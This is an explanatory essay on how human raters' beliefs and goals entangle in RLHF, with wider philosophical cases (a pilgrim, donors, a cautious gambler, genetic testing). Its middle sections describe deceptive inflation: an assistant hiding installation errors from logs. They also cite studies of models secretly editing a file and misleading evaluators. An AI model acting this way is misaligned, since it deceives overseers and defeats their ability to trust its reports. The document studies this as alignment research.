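The future a rater imagines depends partly on how capable they think the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car arrives and −100 if it falls, and the long road is worth 6. A rater who thinks the trained car will fall 1% of the time values the short road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the car will really fall 5% of the time, the short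 road is worth only 4.5, so the rater has taught the car to take the worse road.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore measure advantage against the behaviour that the rater expects from the trained system, not against perfect behaviour. They define the ideal beliefs as those that would lead the rater to make the choices that produce the best trained system. If the rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, then

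J ≥ J* − δ / (1 − γ)

where J is the trained system's expected total reward, J* is what it would have been with ideal beliefs, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With δ at 4.4, as on the cliff road, and γ at 0.9, the loss can't exceed 44. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and never slip, and that the trained system obeys every preference. For several errors, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest one in place of δ. This seems too optimistic when a rater overrates one action and underrates its alternative in the same situation, because the two errors add up and can double the loss.

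Whether raters should be confident or cautious about a system depends partly on how capable it is. If the system is capable of perfect behaviour and raters can give it unlimited error-free comparisons, they should assume it will behave perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues studied less capable systems by training one on a grid of 49 squares with cliffs and making it move at random some of the time. When half its moves were random, a simulated rater who knew this trained it to an average score of −7.4, while one who assumed perfect control trained it to −8.5. Accurate beliefs also gave the best result when 30% of the moves were random and when none were. When 10% were random, however, assuming perfect control gave a score of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the accurate belief.

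To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair the car drove legally along the same route, quickly in one video and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened up the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The control group didn't differ significantly from either.

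The result is plausible but not very strong. Almost half the participants dropped out of the analysis, and the researchers counted only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The crash video might also have made people nervous about driving in general, although those who had seen it wrote more critical comments about the car's own driving ability.

The study doesn't show how raters combine their goals with these beliefs. If they choose by bootstrapped return, the Alignment Theorem applies whatever they expect of the car, because the future they imagine can include any standard of driving. The program could then learn their goal and plan for the car's real ability. If they choose by advantage, correcting their beliefs before they choose is safer. Dandekar and colleagues recommend doing this with recordings of the current system. The recordings must be representative, because a developer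 who left out the crashes would steer raters towards the answers the developer wanted.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong about what a clip contains. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the rater reads. Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1 because the user wastes time discovering it. A rater who sees a clean log and gives the installation a 70% chance of working will score it 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7. When an installation fails, the assistant therefore earns more by hiding the error than by showing it.

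Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant's work looks better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which a system gives up some actual performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, standard RLHF either finds the best behaviour or produces at least one of these faults. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, because they would then discount clean logs by the right amount. Lang and colleagues consider such raters unrealistic.

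A developer who knows what the rater believes on seeing each log can interpret the ratings better, but the ratings may still not determine what the rater wants. Someone who values a working installation at 13 and a hidden failure at −8 would also rate the clean log at 0.7 × 13 − 0.3 × 8 = 6.7. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It vanishes in some settings, but in others it is so large that a system could do arbitrarily badly by the rater's real standards.

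In that analysis, a rater's belief is a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could have in mind. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace this with a short list of features that the rater thinks are present. In one example, a rater judges computer programs by whether they work, how simple they are, and whether they contain syntax errors or security holes. One of the programs has a security hole, but the rater misses it. The ratings then contain no information about how the rater feels about security holes, so they fit a reward function that favours such holes. Adding a program in which the rater does spot a hole solves the problem, even if they still miss the first one.

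In general, the ambiguity vanishes if one can build every combination of features that can really occur by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the rater perceives. The developer still has to know which features the rater perceived in each sample. Lang and Forré assume this is easier than finding out what the rater wants, but they point out that it depends on the features. If "goodness" were the only feature, knowing how much of it each program really contains would already mean knowing the rater's goals. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to stand in for raters' concepts, but they haven't tested this.

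Small errors in inferred beliefs can also limit how well a program learns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a program that has to estimate hidden facts, such as what a user intends, before it can interpret people's comparisons. The errors are in the program's own beliefs rather than a rater's, but a program that infers a rater's beliefs faces a similar difficulty. The paper gives an upper bound on the error in the learned rewards. One part of the bound comes from having too few comparisons, and collecting four times as many halves it. Another part comes from errors in the estimated beliefs. Extra comparisons don't directly reduce this part, and halving it requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. The bound holds only if old belief errors fade quickly enough as new observations arrive.

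### From clips to language models

Two 2024 studies cited by Lang and Forré give direct evidence that language models can exploit raters' false beliefs. In Denison and colleagues' study, a language model secretly changed a file, which convinced a simulated evaluator that the model had completed a checklist. In Wen and colleagues' study, models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

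The proposed remedies have been tested in much more artificial settings. Marklund and Van Roy used a small grid and simulated raters, Dandekar and colleagues trained their systems on another grid, and Zolnouri and Cayci used synthetic data. These tests also leave out a difficulty that language models pose. When a rater compares two complete answers to the same question, each answer works like a one-step clip that ends in a different state, so V never cancels out and the comparisons reveal only the sum of r and V.

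Suppose a rater prefers an answer that recommends vitamin C for a cold to one that recommends rest. The rater may like taking vitamins or may believe that vitamin C cures colds, and no number of comparisons between complete answers to that question will show which. A developer could ask again a week later, after showing the rater how people who followed each answer fared. That choice would depend less on the rater's forecast, but it would take much longer to collect. Showing the rater results is easier when a model works on a task such as repairing a program, because the developer can run the program before asking for a choice.

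## A pilgrim, a donor and a cautious gambler: when goals and beliefs are mixed

We can find out what the vitamin C rater wants by asking a better question, but some goals are harder to separate from beliefs. Even if we knew everything a person thinks and feels, we might not know what to hold fixed when we correct their probabilities. A goal may presuppose something false, or depend on a moral view that could be mistaken. A person may also weigh risks in an unusual way, or care about what they themselves believe.

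### A pilgrim without a God

A pilgrim wants above all to do God's will, and plans to walk to a distant shrine because he thinks God wants him to. Suppose the walk is worth 100 to him if he is right, and sore feet and lost wages subtract 5 either way. At a credence of 0.95, the walk's expected value is 95 − 5 = 90. If someone lowers his credence to 0.1, the expected value is 5, so he should still go. Below 0.05, he should stay at home. Lowering his credence is ordinary belief correction and leaves his goal unchanged.

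The pilgrim also tells the truth, works hard and nurses the sick for God's sake. If the corrected probability is zero and his utility function is held fixed, these acts have no value, and he would be indifferent between nursing a sick man and walking past him, which few people would call what he really wanted.

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of a wider problem. An ontology, in this sense, is a model of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and it can no longer work out which states are good. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher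 John Wentworth asks what a machine should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts.

One response is to let the aim lapse. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that some desires are conditional. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains their view with the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. If there is no Santa, the desire is cancelled rather than frustrated, like a bet on a race that never takes place. One test of whether a desire is conditional in this way is whether its failure is bad from the person's own point of view. If you want tea with sugar and there is no sugar, you have missed something you wanted. A pilgrim who shrugs and goes home had a conditional desire, while one who is heartbroken wanted there to be a God to serve. Either way, nothing he can do will satisfy the aim, so it no longer favours one action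 over another. Whether the desire was conditional therefore matters more for judging how well his life is going than for advising him. Letting the aim lapse also assumes that he has enough other desires to live by.

De Blanc tries to reinterpret the goal by translating it into the new model. Let φ(o|s) be the probability with which the translation matches a state s of the new model to a state o of the old one. The new state then has the utility

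U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U(o)

summed over the old states. A computer searches for the φ, and for a second rule that translates back, that make each model as good as possible at standing in for the other. If the machine translates its situation into the old model, predicts there what an action will do and translates the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts. The two models should also lead the machine to expect the same observations.

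De Blanc tried this on a machine whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, and which can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its original model of the corridor has four positions, and it then learns that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model, and the new middle position about equally with each of the two old inner ones. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand one step from the left-hand end, the result would be less clear, with a utility of 1 for the second position and about 0.5 for the third.

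The pilgrim's new model has nothing that corresponds to God, whereas every corridor has a right-hand end. Suppose he has always learned God's will from a bishop, who says the same words in the new model even though there is no God. Everything the pilgrim can observe stays the same, so a translation of this kind would probably match "God wants me to go" with "the bishop tells me to go", and the pilgrim would serve the bishop. That is right only if he cared about God's role in his picture of the world, whoever filled it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offers it as a start. In a sequel to *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher Abram Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and would want a machine to stop gracefully when there is none instead of using the least bad one.

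Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, a page by Yudkowsky, recommends tracing the aim back to whatever the person cared about before adopting the false theory. Its main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake, until scientists show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks these people should go on valuing warm summers, because warmth was always the motion of particles, though they could instead despair that the world contains no real warmth. Suppose they had earlier come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and decided that caloric was what they valued. When they learn that there is no such fluid, they can return to the liking for warmth that they had before anyone thought of caloric, and needn't look for the nearest substitute, such as electricity.

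The pilgrim could likewise go back to the feelings behind his faith, perhaps compassion or a sense of fairness, and work out how to act on them in a world without God. This assumes his faith had such feelings behind it. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with an urge to obey a Hive Queen they feel knows everything. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They would probably ask the queen what to do, but they could also accept commands from queens who merely know a lot, or try to build one who knows more.

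Going back can also lose too much. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped produce the movement against slavery, for example through the belief that God created all souls equal. Someone who discarded everything that grew out of such beliefs might lose the conviction that all people have rights. Arbital therefore leaves open how much of a person's explicit morality to keep.

We can't use better probabilities to choose between these responses, because a man who has stopped caring, one who serves the bishop and one who has returned to compassion would each be content to stay as he is. Demski describes people who say they should be honest, work hard and not murder relatives because this keeps their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop both, or keep only what they would have come to value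 anyway. A helper who can predict their reaction can rely on that prediction if they would trust the reaction themselves. The case is harder when someone wouldn't trust their own reaction and wants help to think it through before anyone acts.

The deeper aim is probably the best guess at what most pilgrims want. A man who says he feeds his children because God commands it will usually go on feeding them if he loses his faith, in which case his account of his goals was wrong. Wei Dai, in *Ontological crisis in humans*, suspects that people rarely translate their values into a new model of the world. He suggests that they keep the old model, with its values, and use the new physics only where they need it. Whether a particular pilgrim would keep his compassion is a psychological question, and the best evidence would come from people who have lost their faith.

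The pilgrim may also reject the correction. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that people have no reason to want a machine to combine their goals with its beliefs unless they trust those beliefs. If the machine believes the moon is made of blue cheese, a perfect copy of your utility function won't make its plans good in your view. If you trust the machine, your own way of forming beliefs already leads you to accept its findings. The pilgrim trusts his bishop about God more than he trusts any machine, so a helper who overrides him can't claim that he would agree.

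### Two donors who expect to save a billion lives

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a forum post, describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both used to fund a malaria charity. They thought that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Funding it was therefore as good as saving an expected 100,000 lives, fewer than they could save by preventing malaria. Both later switched to funding the research. April had come to think it had a 10% chance of working. Autumn still put the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about the importance of the far future had convinced her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Either change raises the expected value of the research to the equivalent of 1 billion lives saved.

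If a better-informed adviser puts the chance at 1%, April's expected total falls to 100 million lives and Autumn's rises to 1 trillion. If another project would certainly save 500 million lives, April should switch to it and Autumn should not. Unlike Anna and Ben, the donors can tell the adviser why they changed their minds. But the adviser still has to decide whether to hold Autumn's figure of 100 trillion lives fixed.

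Better information could correct part of that figure. Autumn presumably combines a forecast of how many people could live in the future with a judgement about how much each of them matters. If she learned that the future could hold only 1 trillion people, the figure would fall but her moral view would stay the same. The judgement is the difficult part, because April may accept the same forecast and still give no weight to people who don't exist yet. They would then disagree only about ethics.

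Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. If they are right, Autumn has a credence in the claim that future lives count fully, and that credence may be too high. Suppose an ideally informed person would give the claim a credence of 0.2 and otherwise agree with April. Success is then worth 0.2 × 100 trillion + 0.8 × 10 billion, or about 20 trillion lives, so a 1% chance of success is worth about 200 billion. The same calculation applies to April, whose credence was too low. Once their credences are corrected, the two donors agree completely, because the only goal left in U is to do as much good as possible.

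That would make belief correction much more powerful, but also easier to abuse. There can be no record of how often future lives turn out to matter, and a betting market on the question could never pay out. Using the adviser's 0.2 would replace one person's moral opinion with another's. The sum also works only if "a life saved" is the same amount of good on both moral views.

Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgement mainly expresses an attitude, such as approval, or a commitment to act in a certain way. On their view, Autumn's concern for future people belongs in U, alongside Fred's desire for the diamond. The adviser should correct the estimated chance of success and leave the concern alone, so April and Autumn will go on disagreeing. Non-cognitivists can still criticise an attitude that rests on a factual mistake or clashes with the person's other attitudes. They have more trouble explaining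 why Autumn felt she had discovered something when she read the moral arguments, and why she thinks her earlier self was wrong. Cognitivists have trouble explaining why a belief about what is good would move anyone to give money away.

### Lewis's argument

A cognitivist could answer that wanting something just is believing it to be good. There would then be no separate desires to hold fixed while correcting someone's beliefs. David Lewis defended Hume's view against this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988). Richard Bradley and Christian List restate his argument in a few steps in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009).

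Let p be a claim such as "the grant goes ahead", and let p° be the claim that p is desirable. According to the theory that Lewis attacks, the strength of a person's desire for p is their credence in p°:

U(p) = P(p°)

Lewis adds the assumption that learning p doesn't change how much a person desires p. This sounds reasonable, because when Autumn asks herself how good the grant would be, she is already imagining that it goes ahead. If the theory and the assumption both hold before and after she learns p, then

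P(p°|p) = P(p°)

which means that the grant's going ahead can never be evidence about whether it is desirable.

Someone can easily learn something that breaks this rule. Suppose Autumn gives p and p° a credence of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A reliable friend then tells her only that p and p° are not both true. Three equally likely combinations remain, and p° is true in one of them, so her desire for the grant should be one-third. If she then learns that the grant is going ahead, p° must be false, so learning p should lower her desire for p to 0. Lewis concluded that, except in trivial cases, the theory is inconsistent.

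Bradley and List reply that the argument succeeds only where its extra assumption is implausible. They separate factual claims, such as how much the research costs, from evaluative ones, such as how much future people matter. If a person treats the two kinds of claim as independent, learning facts never changes their evaluative credences, and the theory is consistent with Lewis's assumption. The friend's message creates a problem because it is about both the grant and its desirability. After hearing it, Autumn should expect her opinion of the grant to depend on whether the grant goes ahead, so she has no reason to insist that learning p must leave her desire unchanged.

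*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further and argues that Lewis's assumption conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. On that theory's usual scale, a claim certain to be true has a desirability of 0, so a person's desire for something should drop to 0 once they are sure of having it. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggests that rational people desire things in proportion to their expected goodness, a view that both Hume's followers and his opponents can accept. This view fits the donors, who multiply the chance of success by the amount of good it would do.

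The replies to Lewis seem strong, but Autumn's moral view could be a belief even if he was right. She may believe that future people count and have a separate desire to do good, in which case correcting the belief would leave the desire unchanged. The adviser could ask what she would do if she became convinced that future people don't count. If she would stop funding the research at once, her view works as a belief. If she would still care about people in the far future and feel that she had lost only a theory, she has a desire as well. The adviser may not need to know, because the rival project is worth 500 million lives and Autumn should fund the research whether her expected total is 1 trillion or 200 billion. The answer does matter for April, because the research is worth 100 million lives if the adviser leaves her ethics alone and 200 billion if the adviser corrects them.

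If Autumn wants to do whatever is objectively good, and nothing is objectively good, she is in the pilgrim's position. Arbital discusses people who think of rightness as a basic feature of the universe and learn that it isn't. Yudkowsky would have them keep what they care about and give up only that belief about it.

### A cautious gambler

April and Autumn both give each possible result a weight equal to its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational people may do otherwise. On her theory a person's choices depend on their utilities, their credences and a risk function r, which describes how much they care about the worse and better possibilities. Put an action's outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of the action is

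U(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) × [U(xᵢ) − U(xᵢ₋₁)]

summed from the second outcome to the last. The person counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², less likely improvements count for proportionally less, so the person is cautious.

In Buchak's example, someone choosing between a dull but stable job worth 4 and a job at a start-up has to consider how the start-up might do.

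| The start-up | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.20 | 1 |
| Does moderately well | 0.50 | 4 |
| Does very well | 0.29 | 6 |
| Does amazingly well | 0.01 | 7 |

The expected utility of joining the start-up is 4.01, so an ordinary maximiser should prefer it. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², the calculation takes the guaranteed 1 and adds 0.8² × 3, 0.3² × 2 and a negligible amount for the best case. The total is only 3.10, so this person should choose the stable job. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) has since extended the theory.

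Rhoda, a gambler, also has r(p) = p². A bet with a 50% chance of winning 100, and nothing otherwise, is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her. Max, an ordinary maximiser, thinks the same bet has a 25% chance of winning, so it is worth 25 to him too. If both learn that the true chance is 80%, the bet is worth 64 to Rhoda and 80 to Max. If they are offered a certain 70 instead, Rhoda should take it and Max should bet.

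Offering each of them a bet of 100 on the opposite result would have distinguished them from the start. Rhoda would again value it at 25, while Max would value it at 75. As in Savage's theory, the prize has to be worth the same whichever result wins it. Buchak proves that a person's preferences, if they satisfy certain axioms, fit only one credence function, one risk function and, apart from the choice of scale, one utility function. An adviser can therefore find out how cautious Rhoda is, but still has to decide whether to correct her caution.

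Caution can be mistaken for pessimism. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* mentions professional traders who know the real odds but often price financial products as if losses were more likely, because this simplifies the mathematics. If someone replaced those probabilities with the real ones and changed nothing else, the prices would no longer reflect the traders' caution. The post also describes Bart, who buys bonds instead of shares. More accurate probabilities should change his mind if he grew up during a financial crash and exaggerates the danger, but perhaps not if he is investing his retirement fund and couldn't bear to lose it.

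### Is caution a value or a mistake?

Many sensible people choose as Rhoda does in a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone draws a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. People choose first between options A and B, then between options C and D.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
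| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. An ordinary maximiser who cares only about the money can't have both preferences. If a red ball is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. If any other ball is drawn, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. The pattern is natural for Rhoda. If every pound is worth the same to her, A scores 40, B about 43, C 1,000 and D about 987.

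Buchak argues that knowing the odds and the utilities doesn't settle how much a person should sacrifice in the better cases to improve the worse ones. Rhoda cares more than Max does about what happens if things go badly, but she has no false belief about the urn and pursues what she wants consistently. If this is right, belief correction should apply r to the better probabilities without changing r, so the bet at 80% is worth 64 to her.

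*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also protects caution, by describing the outcomes more fully. If D leaves you with nothing, you get "£0 after taking an avoidable risk", which you may dislike more than plain £0. Caution then becomes an ordinary desire, and the standard formula preserves it. But this makes utilities harder to measure. The textbook describes a mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which of her children gets a treat. Measuring her utilities with lotteries would require a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery" and "Ben gets the treat without a lottery", which is impossible. Doctors who use standard gambles would face the same difficulty with patients who care about risk itself. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds that if outcomes can include anything at all, we can attribute any credences to a person.

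Buchak's article answers two philosophers who think caution is an error. Richard Pettigrew treats the value a person gives an option as an estimate of how good it will turn out to be. Suppose Rhoda can bet 100 on heads, bet 100 on tails, or take a certain 50. She values these options at 25, 25 and 50, while an ordinary maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The maximiser's estimates for the two bets are each wrong by 50, and the squared errors add up to 5,000. Rhoda's are wrong by 75 and 25, and the squared errors add up to 6,250, so her estimates are worse overall.

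Buchak replies that Rhoda is ranking options by how well they serve her aims, not estimating anything, and that scoring errors about good and bad results in the same way assumes the answer to the question in dispute. This seems right, since Rhoda can agree that the bet pays 50 on average.

A different argument appeals to the long run. If Rhoda turns down the coin bet a thousand times at a price of 40, she gives up about 10 each time, and almost certainly ends up roughly 10,000 worse off than Max would be if he knew the odds. But she can avoid this by treating the thousand bets as one decision, because taking them all makes a large total gain almost certain, and her r gives near-certainties almost full weight.

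Rachael Briggs raises a more troubling objection, which we can illustrate with the urn. Before Rhoda chooses between C and D, someone offers her £5 to hear whether the ball is red. If it is red, C and D both pay £1,000. If it isn't, D has a 95% chance of paying £1,200, which is worth 0.95² × 1,200 = 1,083 to her, so she will choose D. She can foresee that listening amounts to choosing D with an extra £5, which she now values at about 992, so she refuses to listen and takes C, worth 1,000. Yet if she had listened and still taken C, she would have had £1,005 whatever the colour.

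Buchak accepts that it is irrational to pass up a better plan that is really available. Rhoda could decide in advance to take C and stick to it, which would get her the £1,005. If she can't commit like this, her later choice is as far outside her control as another person's, so listening and then taking C was never one of her options. Briggs answers that each step is in Rhoda's power when she comes to it. Whoever is right, caution makes it harder for Rhoda to use information well, a problem an ordinary maximiser doesn't have.

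Since r isn't a belief about the world, an adviser who removes Rhoda's caution without consulting her has done more than correct her beliefs. It would be better to show her the calculations, including the £5 she gave up. The adviser should use 64 if she still wants to guard against the worst case, and can use 80 if she decides she has been foolish.

### Preferring not to know

Rhoda refuses information because of what she would do with it, and she would listen if she could commit herself to C. Other people refuse information because having it would itself be bad for them. In an invented case, Nora had a parent with Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that damages the brain, usually from middle age. She has a 50% chance of carrying the gene that causes it, and a blood test would show whether she does. Knowing early wouldn't improve her treatment.

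Nora values the rest of her life at 100 if she doesn't have the gene and at 40 if she does. Good news would add 10 by ending her uncertainty, and bad news would subtract 30 by spoiling her healthy years. The expected value of taking the test is 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 10 = 60, and the expected value of not taking it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, so she doesn't take it.

Asking what a fully informed Nora would want is no help here, because she would have no ignorance left to protect. But as with the detective novels, a helper can still correct her probabilities if the outcomes include what she believes. Write x for the state of her health and money, and b for what she will believe about the gene. The corrected score of an action a is

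Σ Q(x,b|a) U(x,b)

summed over the combinations of x and b. The helper's probability that Nora has the gene is part of Q, while Nora's own opinion is part of the outcome. The helper can be certain about the gene and still choose an action that leaves her uncertain.

Suppose Nora's identical twin, Jane, takes the test and learns that she has the gene, so Nora almost certainly has it too. Jane manages the family's money and has to decide when Nora's pension will start. An early pension adds 10 to the value of Nora's life if she has the gene and 4 if she doesn't, while a late one adds 3 or 12. The late pension is slightly better on Nora's own odds, at 7.5 against 7, but the early one is clearly better on Jane's, at 10 against 3. By choosing the early pension and saying nothing, Jane makes Nora better off by 7. If Jane told her, Nora would choose the early pension herself, but she would lose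 30 by learning the news and end up 23 worse off than with the late pension and no news.

Saying nothing works only if Nora doesn't guess. If the early pension has a probability g of revealing the secret, choosing it is worth 7 − 30g, which is positive only when g is below about 23%. If Nora knew that Jane had taken the test and would switch the pension after a bad result, she could also infer from an unchanged pension that she didn't have the gene.

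Nora's wish not to know may rest on a mistaken forecast, like the firefighter's low opinion of life without a voice. If bad news would lower her score by only 5, because she would recover sooner than she expects, taking the test would score 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 35 = 72.5, and she should take it. A doctor can correct this forecast without revealing anything about her genes, by describing how people who received bad results felt several years later. Jane would find that harder, because Nora might wonder why Jane had brought it up.

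These sums don't justify Jane acting in secret. Nora may want to run her own affairs, and could reasonably count a pension chosen behind her back as a loss. If Nora asks why it starts so early, Jane has to lie, refuse to answer or tell her. Jane could have avoided much of this by asking Nora, before she took the test, whether she would want Jane to act on the result without revealing it. A similar question would be harder to put to the pilgrim, who may treasure his faith for its own sake, because asking whether he would want to know that there was no God might itself make him doubt.
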